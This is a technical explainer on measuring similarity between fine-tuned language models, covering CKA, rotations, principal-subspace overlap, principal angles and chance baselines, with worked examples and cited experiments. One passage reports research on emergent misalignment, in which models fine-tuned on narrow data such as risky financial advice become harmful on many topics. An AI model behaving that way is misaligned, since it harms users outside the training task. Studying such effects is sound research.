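A constant shift $b$ adds $w \cdot b$ to every score from a probe with weights $w$. The ranking of prompts and the AUC stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold might start to flag everything or nothing. To detect the shift, a researcher can average $\Delta H$ over the prompts before centring, then report the size of this mean shift for each model and the cosine between the two models' mean shifts.

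### Why rotation invariance suits separately trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that rotations do not change. Two networks with different random starting weights may learn the same features but store them in different units, and reordering units is a special case of an orthogonal transformation. Kornblith and colleagues also note that common random initialisations, such as Gaussian ones, are the same in every direction, so applying a fixed rotation to the activations throughout training does not change the distribution of training runs. A measure that depended on the coordinates would therefore mostly reflect the random seed.

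This effect can be large in separately trained language models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language, and tests whether a text's representation in one model can retrieve the matching representation in another. Accuracy was 0.2% with the raw coordinates and 88.7% after a single fitted rotation. Native axes do agree slightly, as described earlier, but in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, a fitted rotation aligned the representations far better than the native axes did in all 12 models tested.

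This reason does not apply to fine-tuned copies of one base model. If A and B write to different directions, the training routes caused the difference, which is part of what the comparison should measure.

In *POUR*, a method for making image classifiers forget a class, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) chose CKA because it is robust to random initialisation and rotation. This is a good reason to use it when comparing the edited model with one retrained from scratch. But they also use it to compare the edited model with the original. Those two models share coordinates, so a rotation between them would be a real change that CKA would miss.

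Han reports that two models can have high CKA without matching in function. After damaging a language model, Han trained it until its activations had a CKA of about 0.99 with the original's at each layer. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was still 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's, and the two models almost never agreed on the most likely next token. Training on the original's output probabilities instead brought perplexity to within about 1% of the original's and agreement to 98%, without bringing the activations any closer.

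Han attributes the failure to rotation invariance, since a model can match the original's Gram matrix in coordinates that its later layers cannot use. This is plausible, but missing low-variance directions could also explain the failure. Ding and colleagues had shown that CKA barely changes when such directions disappear, so the repaired model could have lacked some of them and still scored 0.99. Also, Han's training procedure was designed to restore the representation, which ordinary fine-tuning does not aim to do.

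### Rotating a transformer together with its weights

Comparing coordinates directly can produce the opposite error, because of the symmetry described earlier: rotating the residual stream and the weights together leaves a transformer's function unchanged. The joint rotation takes four steps:

1. Multiply the token embeddings by $R$, so that the stream carries $xR$ instead of $x$.
2. Most current models apply RMSNorm before each part, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so $\text{RMSNorm}(xR) = \text{RMSNorm}(x)R$.
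3. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $R^\top W$. Since $(xR)(R^\top W) = xW$, the queries, keys, values and MLP inputs are the same as before, and so are the attention patterns.
4. Replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $WR$. Each part's output then arrives already rotated, and adding it to $xR$ gives the old sum multiplied by $R$.

The matrix that produces the next-token scores also reads from the stream, so step 3 covers it and the scores don't change. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, uses this symmetry, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves it for a whole transformer block. Normalisation layers often also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks step 2 unless one first moves the gain into the next matrix. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of each vector. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*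 (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by absorbing the extra operations into neighbouring matrices.

In the advice example, B's later layers could have changed to use axis 3 exactly as A's later layers use axis 2. The cosine between the edits would still be 0, but the two models would be doing the same computation in different coordinates.

It is less clear that fine-tuning produces such rotations. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that SFT and reinforcement learning both mainly rotate the singular vectors of weight matrices rather than change the singular values. Its explanation is that training can rotate one matrix and counter-rotate the next while barely increasing the loss or penalties. However, if a rotation leaves the loss unchanged, no gradient pushes training towards it, so the drift would have to come from noise or from the details of the optimiser.

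Large rotations would also be visible in the weights. If a plane of the residual stream rotates by an angle $\theta$, every matrix that reads from that plane must change by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times the size of its weights there to keep computing the same thing. This factor is 1.4 for 90° and 0.17 for 10°. If $\Delta W$ is only 1% of $W$ along those directions, a joint rotation cannot explain perpendicular edits. Frozen matrices cannot compensate for a rotation at all. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, LoRA changed only the attention matrices, so rotating any direction that the MLPs read would have changed what the MLPs compute.

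*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a similar rule for small transformers trained from different seeds. It hypothesises that these models compute the same function up to a rotation, but that shared input and output weights fix some directions while the interior ones rotate. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with every weight in common, so their coordinates should be even more constrained.

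### Comparing direct alignment with the best rotation

A researcher can test whether a rotation accounts for the difference between two models by measuring their similarity with and without one. For centred matrices $X$ and $Y$,

$$s_{\text{direct}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(X^\top Y)}{\lVert X \rVert\,\lVert Y \rVert} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{rotated}} = \frac{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}{\lVert X \rVert\,\lVert Y \rVert}$$

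where the $\sigma$'s are the singular values of $Y^\top X$. The first score is the ordinary cosine between the two matrices. The second is the highest cosine that any rotation or reflection of $Y$ can reach. Finding that rotation is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, give the standard solution: if $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the best choice is $R = UV^\top$.

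In the advice example, the whole activations score 0.5 and the edits score 0 when compared directly, and both score 1 after rotation. If the direct and rotated scores are both high, the routes moved the same prompts in the same directions. If both are low, the directions differ and so do the patterns across prompts. If only the rotated score is high, the patterns match but the directions don't, and it remains to check whether the later layers have adapted.

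Allowing only rotations makes this a stricter test than fitting an arbitrary linear map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that rotations are the natural comparison because normalisation layers fix the angles between a network's directions. Without those layers, the network could absorb any invertible linear map into its weights, and the angles would be arbitrary. The paper also reports that when steering vectors were transferred between models, including language models and vision transformers, the best rotation gave 81% to 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map.

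The rotated score is easy to inflate because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters. With far fewer prompts than dimensions, a rotation can match two unrelated sets of random activations almost perfectly. Fitting $R$ on half of the prompts and computing the score on the other half corrects for this.

The choice of prompts also matters. If B has rotated its coordinates, its $\Delta H$ contains that rotation as well as the task edit. One option is to fit $R$ on the whole activations for ordinary text that neither route trained on. If $R$ is close to the identity, the coordinates have probably stayed in place, and perpendicular edits really do lie in different directions. But this works only for directions that vary on ordinary text. In the advice example, such text might never use axes 2 and 3, in which case it could not show whether B had swapped them. Both models'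 activations should also come from the same layer, because *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites measurements indicating that a feature's coordinates can rotate with depth even within one model.

Stitching directly tests whether one model's later layers can use another model's activations. For example, a researcher runs the first 20 layers of A and passes the activations to layer 21 of B. If the combined model works without adjustment, B's later layers can use A's coordinates. If it works only after the researcher rotates the activations, the two models use different coordinates.

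Csiszárik and colleagues joined the first half of one image classifier to the second half of another trained from a different seed. With no transformation between the halves, a small ten-layer network had an average cross-entropy of 6.99 on a ten-class task, where guessing all classes equally would give 2.3. Training a linear layer between the halves often brought accuracy close to the original's. In the later layers, the best rotation did as well as the best linear map fitted by least squares. Models fine-tuned from the same base should need much less correction, so if they failed when joined without a rotation, that would be stronger evidence of a difference than the same failure in separately trained networks.

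### Low CKA between models that compute the same function

CKA can also be close to 0 when two models do the same thing. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove this with a construction that uses two features whose patterns across inputs are uncorrelated. Network A has $M$ units that carry the first feature and one that carries the second. Network B has one unit for the first and $M$ for the second. Whenever a feature has $M$ copies, each copy gets $1/M$ of its outgoing weight, so the next layer receives the same input in both networks and the outputs are identical. But the copies count in the Gram matrix, and

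$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2 + 1}$$

The CKA score is 0.20 for 10 copies and 0.02 for 100. It falls because CKA is sensitive to stretching one direction relative to another, though not to rotation or overall scaling.

Fine-tuned siblings are unlikely to differ this much in whole activations, since they inherit the same units from the base, but their edits can. Suppose routes A and B both move prompts along the same two directions, and movement along one direction is uncorrelated with movement along the other. If A's movement has ten times as much variance along the first direction, and B's has ten times as much along the second, then CKA on $\Delta H$ is 0.20 even though the two edits span the same subspace.

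Csiszárik and colleagues saw the same mismatch in trained networks, where stitched models that performed well could have different CKA values. They also cite an example of the opposite error from Mirzadeh and colleagues, who studied networks that learn tasks in sequence. In those networks, CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks fell drastically.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a low raw CKA "by itself proves little", while a score near 1 guarantees that some rotation and overall rescaling bring the two sets of activations close together. How near 1 the score must be depends on the number of dimensions. If $c$ is the CKA score, $\gamma$ the participation ratio of the target activations and $r$ the rank of the difference between the two rescaled Gram matrices, their bound implies

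$$\text{relative squared error after rotation} \le \sqrt{\frac{2r(1-c)}{\gamma}}$$

For two models with 4,096 dimensions, $r$ can be as high as 8,192. With $\gamma = 50$ and a CKA of 0.99, the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because predicting the mean for every prompt already gives an error of 1. With a CKA of 0.9999, the bound is 0.18. These bounds describe the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller. Even a perfect fit would not show whether the models agree without the rotation.

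Their theory also suggests looking for fixed coordinates in an MLP's hidden units. Unlike the residual stream, these units have privileged axes, because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each unit separately and a general rotation would change the function. Comparing the hidden units of A and B directly therefore avoids most of the ambiguity. The theorems require networks with no redundant units, a condition that fine-tuned language models may not meet. However, siblings start from the same weights, which already gives a natural match between their units.

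### Similar activations that need different updates

A high CKA score is also of little use for predicting how training will change the weights that use the compared activations. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) shows this for the output matrix, which produces the next-token scores. On one example, the gradient for this matrix is the outer product of the activation $a$ and the error $e$ (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). For two examples, the inner product of the gradients is $(a \cdot a')(e \cdot e')$, and CKA leaves out the second factor because it depends only on the activations.

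Suppose two tasks use the same prompts, but one has the answers "Yes" and "No" and the other has "True" and "False". The model chooses only among the allowed answers for each task and gives each a probability of 0.5. In the order Yes, No, True, False, the error is (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) when "Yes" is correct and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) when "True" is correct. The inner product of these errors is 0, so the updates for the two tasks are perpendicular even though their activations are identical and have a CKA of 1.

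Sweeney measures this with Fisher alignment. Each task has a Fisher matrix, which is the average outer product of each gradient with itself. Fisher alignment is the cosine between two such matrices. For the output matrix, the numerator of that cosine is the average of $(a \cdot a')^2(e \cdot e')^2$ over pairs of examples.

Sweeney tested this in practice on Llama-3.1-8B, with its full vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, by predicting which of five other answer pairs would be the best LoRA training data for a given pair. The prompts stayed the same and only the answer words changed. Predictions based on activation similarity were right 20% of the time, which is chance. Those based on an estimate of Fisher alignment were right 66.7% of the time, and those based on the similarity of the errors alone were right 72.2% of the time.

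Sweeney designed that test so that activations could not help. In another test, on 100 ordinary text domains with 24 candidates each, activation similarity identified the best source 46.3% of the time and Fisher alignment 45.7%. Both tests used an uncentred relative of CKA as the activation measure, and the formal result covers only the output matrix. It also predicts updates from the starting model, whereas a comparison of training routes is about edits already made.

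The argument still applies to the first step of training, because routes that train on the same stored answers begin with identical activations. Their first updates can therefore differ only through the errors and the weights that each loss puts on them. In the earlier example with four stored answers, a wrong answer had a weight of 1 in SFT and −0.15 in offline GRPO, so the two losses push the output matrix in opposite directions on that answer. Fisher alignment would not detect this reversal because it squares the inner products, but the signed cosine between that answer's two updates would be −1.

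## Measuring the overlap of principal subspaces

Subspace overlap compares the directions that two edits use, which CKA ignores. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute each model's change from the base, either $\Delta W$ for one weight matrix or $\Delta H$ for one layer.
2. If using $\Delta H$, subtract its mean over the prompts and set that mean aside.
3. Take the singular value decomposition and keep the $k$ strongest directions, as the columns of $U_a$ for model A and $U_b$ for model B.
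4. Multiply them to get $U_a^\top U_b$, a $k \times k$ table of cosines between A's axes and B's.
5. Square the entries, add them up and divide by $k$.

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert^2}{k}$$

*LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation, used this measure to compare updates to GPT-3. The score is 1 when the subspaces are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

### Why comparing the full weights hides the edit

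The comparison needs the subtraction because the principal subspaces of the full weight matrices $W$ barely change in fine-tuning. In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned an image model on eight classification datasets. From each query, key and value matrix, they kept enough singular directions to hold 95% of the squared size. The overlap between the subspace spanned by these directions and the corresponding subspace in the pretrained model was above 0.995 on every dataset.

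If two fine-tuned models each overlap their base by 0.995, the triangle inequality means that they overlap each other by at least 0.98, even if their edits have nothing in common. As in the four-prompt example with a CKA of 81/82, this happens because the part inherited from the base is much larger than the edit. Large subspaces also overlap by chance, and capturing 95% of the squared size often took 10% to 50% of the dimensions. But chance does not fully explain the high overlap, which stayed at 0.9 or more when Ge and colleagues varied the number of directions in three layers.

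The edit also tends to lie outside the strongest directions of $W$. *LoRA* reports that in GPT-3, the top four directions of an update overlapped the top 10% of $W$'s directions by barely more than 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a random update. Comparing only the strongest directions of $W$ would therefore miss most of such an edit.

$\Delta W$ is better for studying what training changed in a particular matrix, and $\Delta H$ is better for studying how all the changes up to a given layer affect the model's processing of a particular set of prompts.

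### Removing the mean of the activation difference

Suppose fine-tuning moves every prompt 5 units along one direction and moves each prompt about 1 unit in various other directions. Without centring, the strongest singular direction of $\Delta H$ is almost exactly the constant shift. Two methods that add the same shift will have an overlap near 1 at $k=1$, even if their prompt-specific changes are very different.

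*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) centres activation differences to remove the mean shift, so that the leading directions reflect variation around it. But the mean shift may be what training added, as with a steering vector. After centring, a steering vector has no overlap score at the layer where it is added. The mean shift should therefore be reported separately, as with CKA.

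A shared component can also dominate after centring. Sharma and colleagues compared five kinds of refusal, including refusals of copyright requests and of deceptive requests. They took differences between matched prompts within one model, where one prompt elicited a refusal and the other did not, but the later steps are the same. Most pairs of categories initially had a high overlap. After the researchers removed the two directions that correlated best with the model's preference for refusing over complying, the overlaps ranged from low to high.

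The principal subspaces of two fine-tuned models might overlap mainly because both models learned to write longer answers. Removing a direction that tracks length would test this, but it would also discard any part of the task-related change along that direction, so the score before removal is worth reporting too.

### Directions written and directions read

For a weight update, the singular value decomposition describes what happens to an input $x$:

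$$\Delta W x = \sigma_1 u_1 (v_1 \cdot x) + \sigma_2 u_2 (v_2 \cdot x) + \dots$$

An update therefore reads the directions given by its right singular vectors $v$ and writes the directions given by its left singular vectors $u$. Two updates can match in one set of directions and differ in the other. For example, both might respond to mentions of a drug, while one writes a direction that leads to a refusal and the other writes a direction that leads to a warning.

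Nikolich and colleagues found that SFT and DPO were much more alike in their strongest read directions, which had a mean absolute cosine of about 0.7, than in their strongest write directions, where it was only 0.11. Changing the random seed, by contrast, mostly altered the read side, because LoRA starts from a random $A$. So an overlap score for $\Delta W$ means little unless we know which side it refers to. *LoRA* reports the read side, while Nikolich and colleagues report principal angles for the write side.

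For a LoRA update $BA$, the columns of $B$ span the write subspace and the rows of $A$ span the read subspace. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that $BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$ for any invertible $R$. Different factors can therefore give the same update, but they always span the same subspaces.

The factors therefore give the right subspaces when $k$ equals the full LoRA rank. A researcher who keeps fewer directions must take the strongest ones from the product $BA$, because $R$ can change which directions look strongest in $A$. *LoRA* decomposed only $A$, so its ranking of directions depends partly on how training happened to divide the update between the two factors.

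With $\Delta H$ there is only one side to compare, and the right singular vectors go into $U_a$ and $U_b$.

### Principal angles

Principal angles describe how two subspaces relate, using one angle per dimension. A single angle isn't enough because two planes can share a line and still tilt away from each other. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to $k$. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) sets out Björck and Golub's classical result that the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $U_a^\top U_b$. Subspace overlap is therefore the mean squared cosine of the principal angles.

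Suppose plane A contains axes 1 and 2 of a three-dimensional space. Plane B contains axis 1 and a vector $w$ that lies 60° from axis 2, at a right angle to axis 1. Then

$$U_a^\top U_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{1^2 + 0.5^2}{2} = 0.625$$

The score doesn't depend on which axes describe each plane. If B's axes are instead the two diagonals between axis 1 and $w$, the table becomes

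$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.707 & 0.707 \\ 0.354 & -0.354 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared cosines still add up to 1.25, so the overlap is still 0.625. Matching the axes one by one gives cosines of 1 and 0.5 with the original axes, but 0.707 and −0.354 with the new ones.

Papers summarise the angles in different ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.75 here. Others report the mean angle, which would be 30°. *LoRA* relates its score to the projection metric $d$, a distance between subspaces defined by $d^2 = k - \sum \cos^2\theta_i$, so the overlap is $1 - d^2/k$. (The paper's appendix prints $(1-d^2)/k$, which is a slip.)

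When the subspaces have different numbers of dimensions, researchers usually divide the overlap by the smaller number. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes, a score of 1 then means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one, not that the two are identical.

### The score that unrelated subspaces receive

Two random subspaces usually overlap somewhat by chance. The expected overlap in $m$ dimensions can be found by projecting one of B's axes, a unit vector $b$, onto A's subspace. Only their relative orientation matters, so either $b$ or the subspace can be treated as random, a symmetry that *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) uses in a proof. Let $b$ be random and let A's subspace be spanned by the first $k$ coordinate axes. The $m$ squared coordinates of $b$ add up to 1 and have equal expected values,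 so each is $1/m$ on average. The squared length of the projection is the sum of the first $k$, which is $k/m$ on average. The same is true of each of B's axes, so the chance level for the overlap is $k/m$.

Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with $m = 4{,}096$ dimensions have an expected overlap of about 0.002. The standard deviation across random pairs is about $\sqrt{2}/m$, or 0.0003. An overlap of 0.01 would therefore be far above chance, even though 99% of the squared length of B's axes would lie outside A's subspace.

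For two directions, researchers usually report the absolute cosine, which has a higher chance level than its square. When the dimension $m$ is large, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$. The mean absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the expected absolute cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$, or 0.012 at $m = 4096$.

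Other ways of reporting similarity have other chance levels:

| Quantity | Chance level | Value at $m = 4096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, $k = 10$ | $k/m$ | 0.002 |
| Overlap of subspaces with 4 and 400 dimensions, divided by the smaller | larger dimension$/m$ | 0.098 |
| Mean unsquared cosine of the principal angles, $k = 10$ | about $0.85\sqrt{k/m}$ | 0.042 |
| Fraction of a vector's length (not squared) within a subspace, $k = 10$ | about $\sqrt{k/m}$ | 0.049 |
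| Absolute cosine of two directions | $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$ | 0.012 |
| Highest cosine between one direction and 16,384 others | about $3.9/\sqrt{m}$ | 0.061 |

For $\Delta W$, $m$ is the number of outputs on the write side and the number of inputs on the read side, so the chance level can differ between matrices in the same layer. At $k=16$, the write-side chance level is 0.004 for a matrix with 4,096 outputs and 0.031 for one with 512. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the top 16 write directions of fine-tuning updates with random subspaces in two small language models. The average overlap was 0.04 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.02 in SmolLM2-360M.

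*GCPO* (2026) uses both sides of an update at once, dividing it into four perpendicular blocks according to whether only the write side, only the read side, both or neither fall within chosen subspaces. For a square matrix, a random update has an expected share of $1-(1-k/m)^2$ of its squared size in the three blocks where at least one side falls within its subspace, which is nearly twice the chance level for one side.

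*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) shows why these formulas matter. The paper compares sparse autoencoders trained on the $\Delta H$ of LoRA models with ones trained on the base model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The top 256 directions of the two kinds of dictionary had a mean principal angle of about 74° in a stream of 3,584 dimensions.

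An angle of 74° is weak evidence of shared structure, because random subspaces of this size have a mean principal angle of about 77° and an overlap of 256/3584, or 0.07. Prasanth K also reports that no angle was below 20°, but chance predicts this too, since the smallest angle between random subspaces would be about 59°.

The paper then matches each new direction with the most similar of 16,384 base directions. The median best cosine was about 0.066, and the paper lists the chance level as roughly zero. Zero is correct for one random pair, but the best of 16,384 random matches in this space also has a median cosine of about 0.066. These results support the paper's conclusion that the dictionaries are largely unrelated, but not its claim of a weak alignment above chance.

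Simulation is a useful check on these formulas. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew 100 samples of random low-rank subspaces in a stream of about 4,000 dimensions and found a mean principal angle of 88.7°. Its random baseline for CKA was as high as 0.2 because both projections being compared came from the same activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a matched random subspace as the control for each weight-space measurement.

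### Choosing how many directions to keep

The choice of $k$ can decide the result. Suppose two routes share their strongest direction exactly and everything else about their edits is unrelated. In 4,096 dimensions the expected scores are:

| $k$ | Overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.245 | 0.244 |
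| 4,096 | 1 | 1 |

As $k$ grows, the score falls because unrelated directions dilute the shared one, then rises again because larger subspaces fill more of the space. The score can also start low. If A's strongest direction is $p$ and its second strongest is $q$, while B has them in the opposite order, the overlap is 0 at $k=1$ and 1 at $k=2$.

Plotting the overlap for many values of $k$, alongside the chance level, avoids having to pick a single $k$. *LoRA* compared a rank-8 update with a rank-64 update in GPT-3 and varied the number of directions separately for each. The two updates shared one direction with a similarity above 0.5, while the other directions overlapped much less. The paper suggests that the other directions may be mostly noise, which would also explain why LoRA of rank 1 did well on the paper's tasks.

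The individual principal angles show the same dilution at a fixed $k$. Using the top ten write directions, Nikolich and colleagues found a median smallest angle of 18.5° between SFT and offline GRPO and a median largest angle of 76°, so the two updates' subspaces are closely aligned in some directions but barely aligned in others.

For SFT and DPO, the median smallest angle was 54.6° and the median largest angle was 90°. A largest angle near 90° shows only that some direction in one subspace is nearly orthogonal to the other subspace. It doesn't support Nikolich and colleagues' inference that nearly every matrix is orthogonal "at every singular index". Random ten-dimensional subspaces would have a smallest angle of about 80° in 1,024 dimensions and 85° in 4,096, so 54.6° indicates a modest amount of shared structure.

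Using the same $k$ for both models can also capture more of one update than the other. The effective rank of an update estimates how many directions it uses in practice. In the same experiments, it was about 16 for SFT and 24.5 for DPO, so ten directions probably left out more of the DPO update. Choosing $k$ separately for each model, for example to capture 90% of its update's squared size, corrects for this but gives subspaces of different dimensions.

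The gaps between singular values matter as well. If two singular values are exactly equal, any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane is a valid choice, and an algorithm returns an arbitrary one. If they are nearly equal, a little noise can rotate the axes a long way. Consider a matrix with strengths 10, 9.9 and 1 along its three axes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 9.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 9.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

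Adding 0.1 to the other entries turns the strongest direction by about 32°, which reduces its cosine with the original to 0.85. But the plane of the two strongest directions hardly moves, and its overlap with the original is 0.9999. The two matrices therefore seem to have clearly different edits at $k=1$ but the same edit at $k=2$. A sharp drop in the singular values is a better place to cut, because the subspace is partly arbitrary if the values just before and just after the cut are close.

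Resampling the prompts shows whether this is a problem for $\Delta H$. Sharma and colleagues resampled theirs and found their two-dimensional subspaces stable, with far more overlap between resamples than between random subspaces.

### Adding strength, counts and reconstruction

Subspace overlap gives the strongest and the weakest of the $k$ directions the same weight. An energy-weighted version instead measures how much of A's edit, by squared size, lies within B's subspace:

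$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \, \lVert U_b^\top u_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Here $u_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are A's directions and singular values. In the example of the two planes, if A's edit has strength 10 along the shared axis and 1 along axis 2, the weighted score is $(100 + 0.25)/101 \approx 0.99$. If the strengths are swapped, it is $(1 + 25)/101 \approx 0.26$. The unweighted overlap is 0.625 in both cases.

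This version uses only A's singular values, so it is not symmetric. Weighting each match by the squared singular values of both models makes it symmetric and gives it the same form as the CKA formula, with directions in place of patterns across prompts. It also has the same weakness as CKA, since one very strong direction can determine the score.

Edits that share different numbers of dimensions can have the same overlap. At $k=10$, an overlap of 0.1 could mean that the edits share one direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, or that all ten principal angles are about 72°. Counting the angles below a threshold distinguishes the two cases. The threshold should be well below the smallest angle that random subspaces produce.

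Cross-reconstruction tests how well the directions from one set of activation differences can rebuild another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that become harmful on many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow one, such as risky financial advice. They computed the mean $\mu$ and the leading directions $v_j$ of $\Delta H$ on the training prompts. They then rebuilt the difference $x$ for each evaluation prompt as

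$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big((x - \mu) \cdot v_j\big)\, v_j$$

and took the cosine between $\hat x$ and $x$, for values of $k$ from 1 to 128. They found moderate to high similarity between the changes on training and evaluation prompts.

To compare training routes, a researcher could use $\mu$ and the directions $v_j$ from model A to reconstruct model B's differences, then score each prompt. The scores could show that A's directions account for B's changes on mathematics problems but not on ordinary text. A high score can come from $\mu$ alone if both routes add a similar constant shift, so Zhang and colleagues also report the cosine between $\mu$ and each $x$.

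### The same subspace used on different prompts

Two edits can have an overlap of 1 and still affect different prompts, like the two edits on the second axis in the four-prompt example. Suppose both routes use a direction $p$ that leads the model to decline to answer, but route A moves questions about drug doses along it and route B moves questions about contracts. The overlap is 1, but CKA on $\Delta H$ is 0 if the two patterns are uncorrelated across the test prompts. Cross-reconstruction doesn't detect the difference either, because it uses each prompt's own position along $p$.

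Subspace overlap also does not distinguish a change from its opposite. Suppose A moves some prompts along $p$ and B moves the same prompts equally far in the opposite direction. One model may then decline more often and the other less often, but overlap and CKA on $\Delta H$ are both 1. The direct cosine between the two activation differences is −1, so it does show the reversal.

Weight updates can have the same problem. Suppose A's update maps $v_1$ to $u_1$ and $v_2$ to $u_2$ with equal strength, while B's maps $v_1$ to $u_2$ and $v_2$ to $u_1$. Their read subspaces are identical and so are their write subspaces, but the updates give different outputs for nearly every input, and the cosine between them is 0.

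Overlap also doesn't reliably predict causal effects. Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for one kind of refusal from the activations and measured how the model's preference for refusing changed on another kind. The effect was weak for some pairs with high overlap and strong for some with low overlap. Removing the subspace for one kind could also affect the other kind far more than the reverse, which a symmetric score cannot predict.

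The table below compares the measures on centred $\Delta H$. None of them depends on the overall size of an edit or on a constant shift.

| How the two edits are related | CKA on $\Delta H$ | Subspace overlap | Direct cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same directions, same prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perpendicular directions, same pattern across prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same direction, uncorrelated patterns across prompts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
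| Same direction, opposite sign on every prompt | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Same two directions and patterns, with variances of 10:1 in A and 1:10 in B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Same directions and patterns, one edit ten times as large | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant shifts only, whether equal or different | undefined | undefined | undefined |

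## Baselines a similarity score needs

A subspace overlap of 0.2 between the updates from two training recipes can mean that the updates are similar or mostly different, depending on two baselines. One is the overlap expected by chance. The other is the same-recipe overlap, measured between two runs of one recipe that differ only in seed or data sample. If chance is 0.002 and the same-recipe overlap is 0.22, the updates from the two recipes are almost as similar as those from repeat runs of one recipe. If chance is 0.125 and the same-recipe overlap is 0.9, the updates are mostly different.

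### How much two runs of one recipe overlap

Muhammad Usman Altaf measured both baselines in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers (SFT), Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the word order scrambled. The optimiser settings were the same throughout, and each model trained on the same number of tokens for every kind of text, about 1.75 million per epoch for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2, over three epochs. Altaf then repeated the SFT, Wikipedia and code runs with a new seed and a new sample of data.

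For each pair of runs, Altaf computed the overlap of the top 16 write directions in every attention and MLP matrix, and averaged over the matrices:

| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Two SFT runs | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Two Wikipedia runs | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Two code runs | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| SFT and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| SFT and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
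| Wikipedia and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| SFT and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| SFT and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Even two SFT runs on the same model have an overlap far below 1. On Qwen, the overlap between SFT and Wikipedia training is 0.22, about two thirds of the overlap between two SFT runs, so the two edits have more in common than 0.22 alone might suggest.

The chance level of 0.04 for Qwen is the average of $k/m$ over the seven matrices in each layer, where $m$ is the number of outputs:

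| Matrices | Outputs | Chance level at $k = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query, attention output, MLP down | 896 | 0.018 |
| Key, value | 128 | 0.125 |
| MLP gate, MLP up | 4,864 | 0.003 |

The average is $(3 \times 0.018 + 2 \times 0.125 + 2 \times 0.003)/7 \approx 0.044$. Without the key and value matrices it would be 0.012, so these two small matrices in each layer account for most of the chance level. An overlap of 0.1 would be below chance in a key matrix but 30 times chance in a gate matrix, which is a good reason to report scores by matrix type as well as the average. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite data, has a similar case in a model whose matrices are only 128 wide, where the 32 directions analysed cover a quarter of the space.

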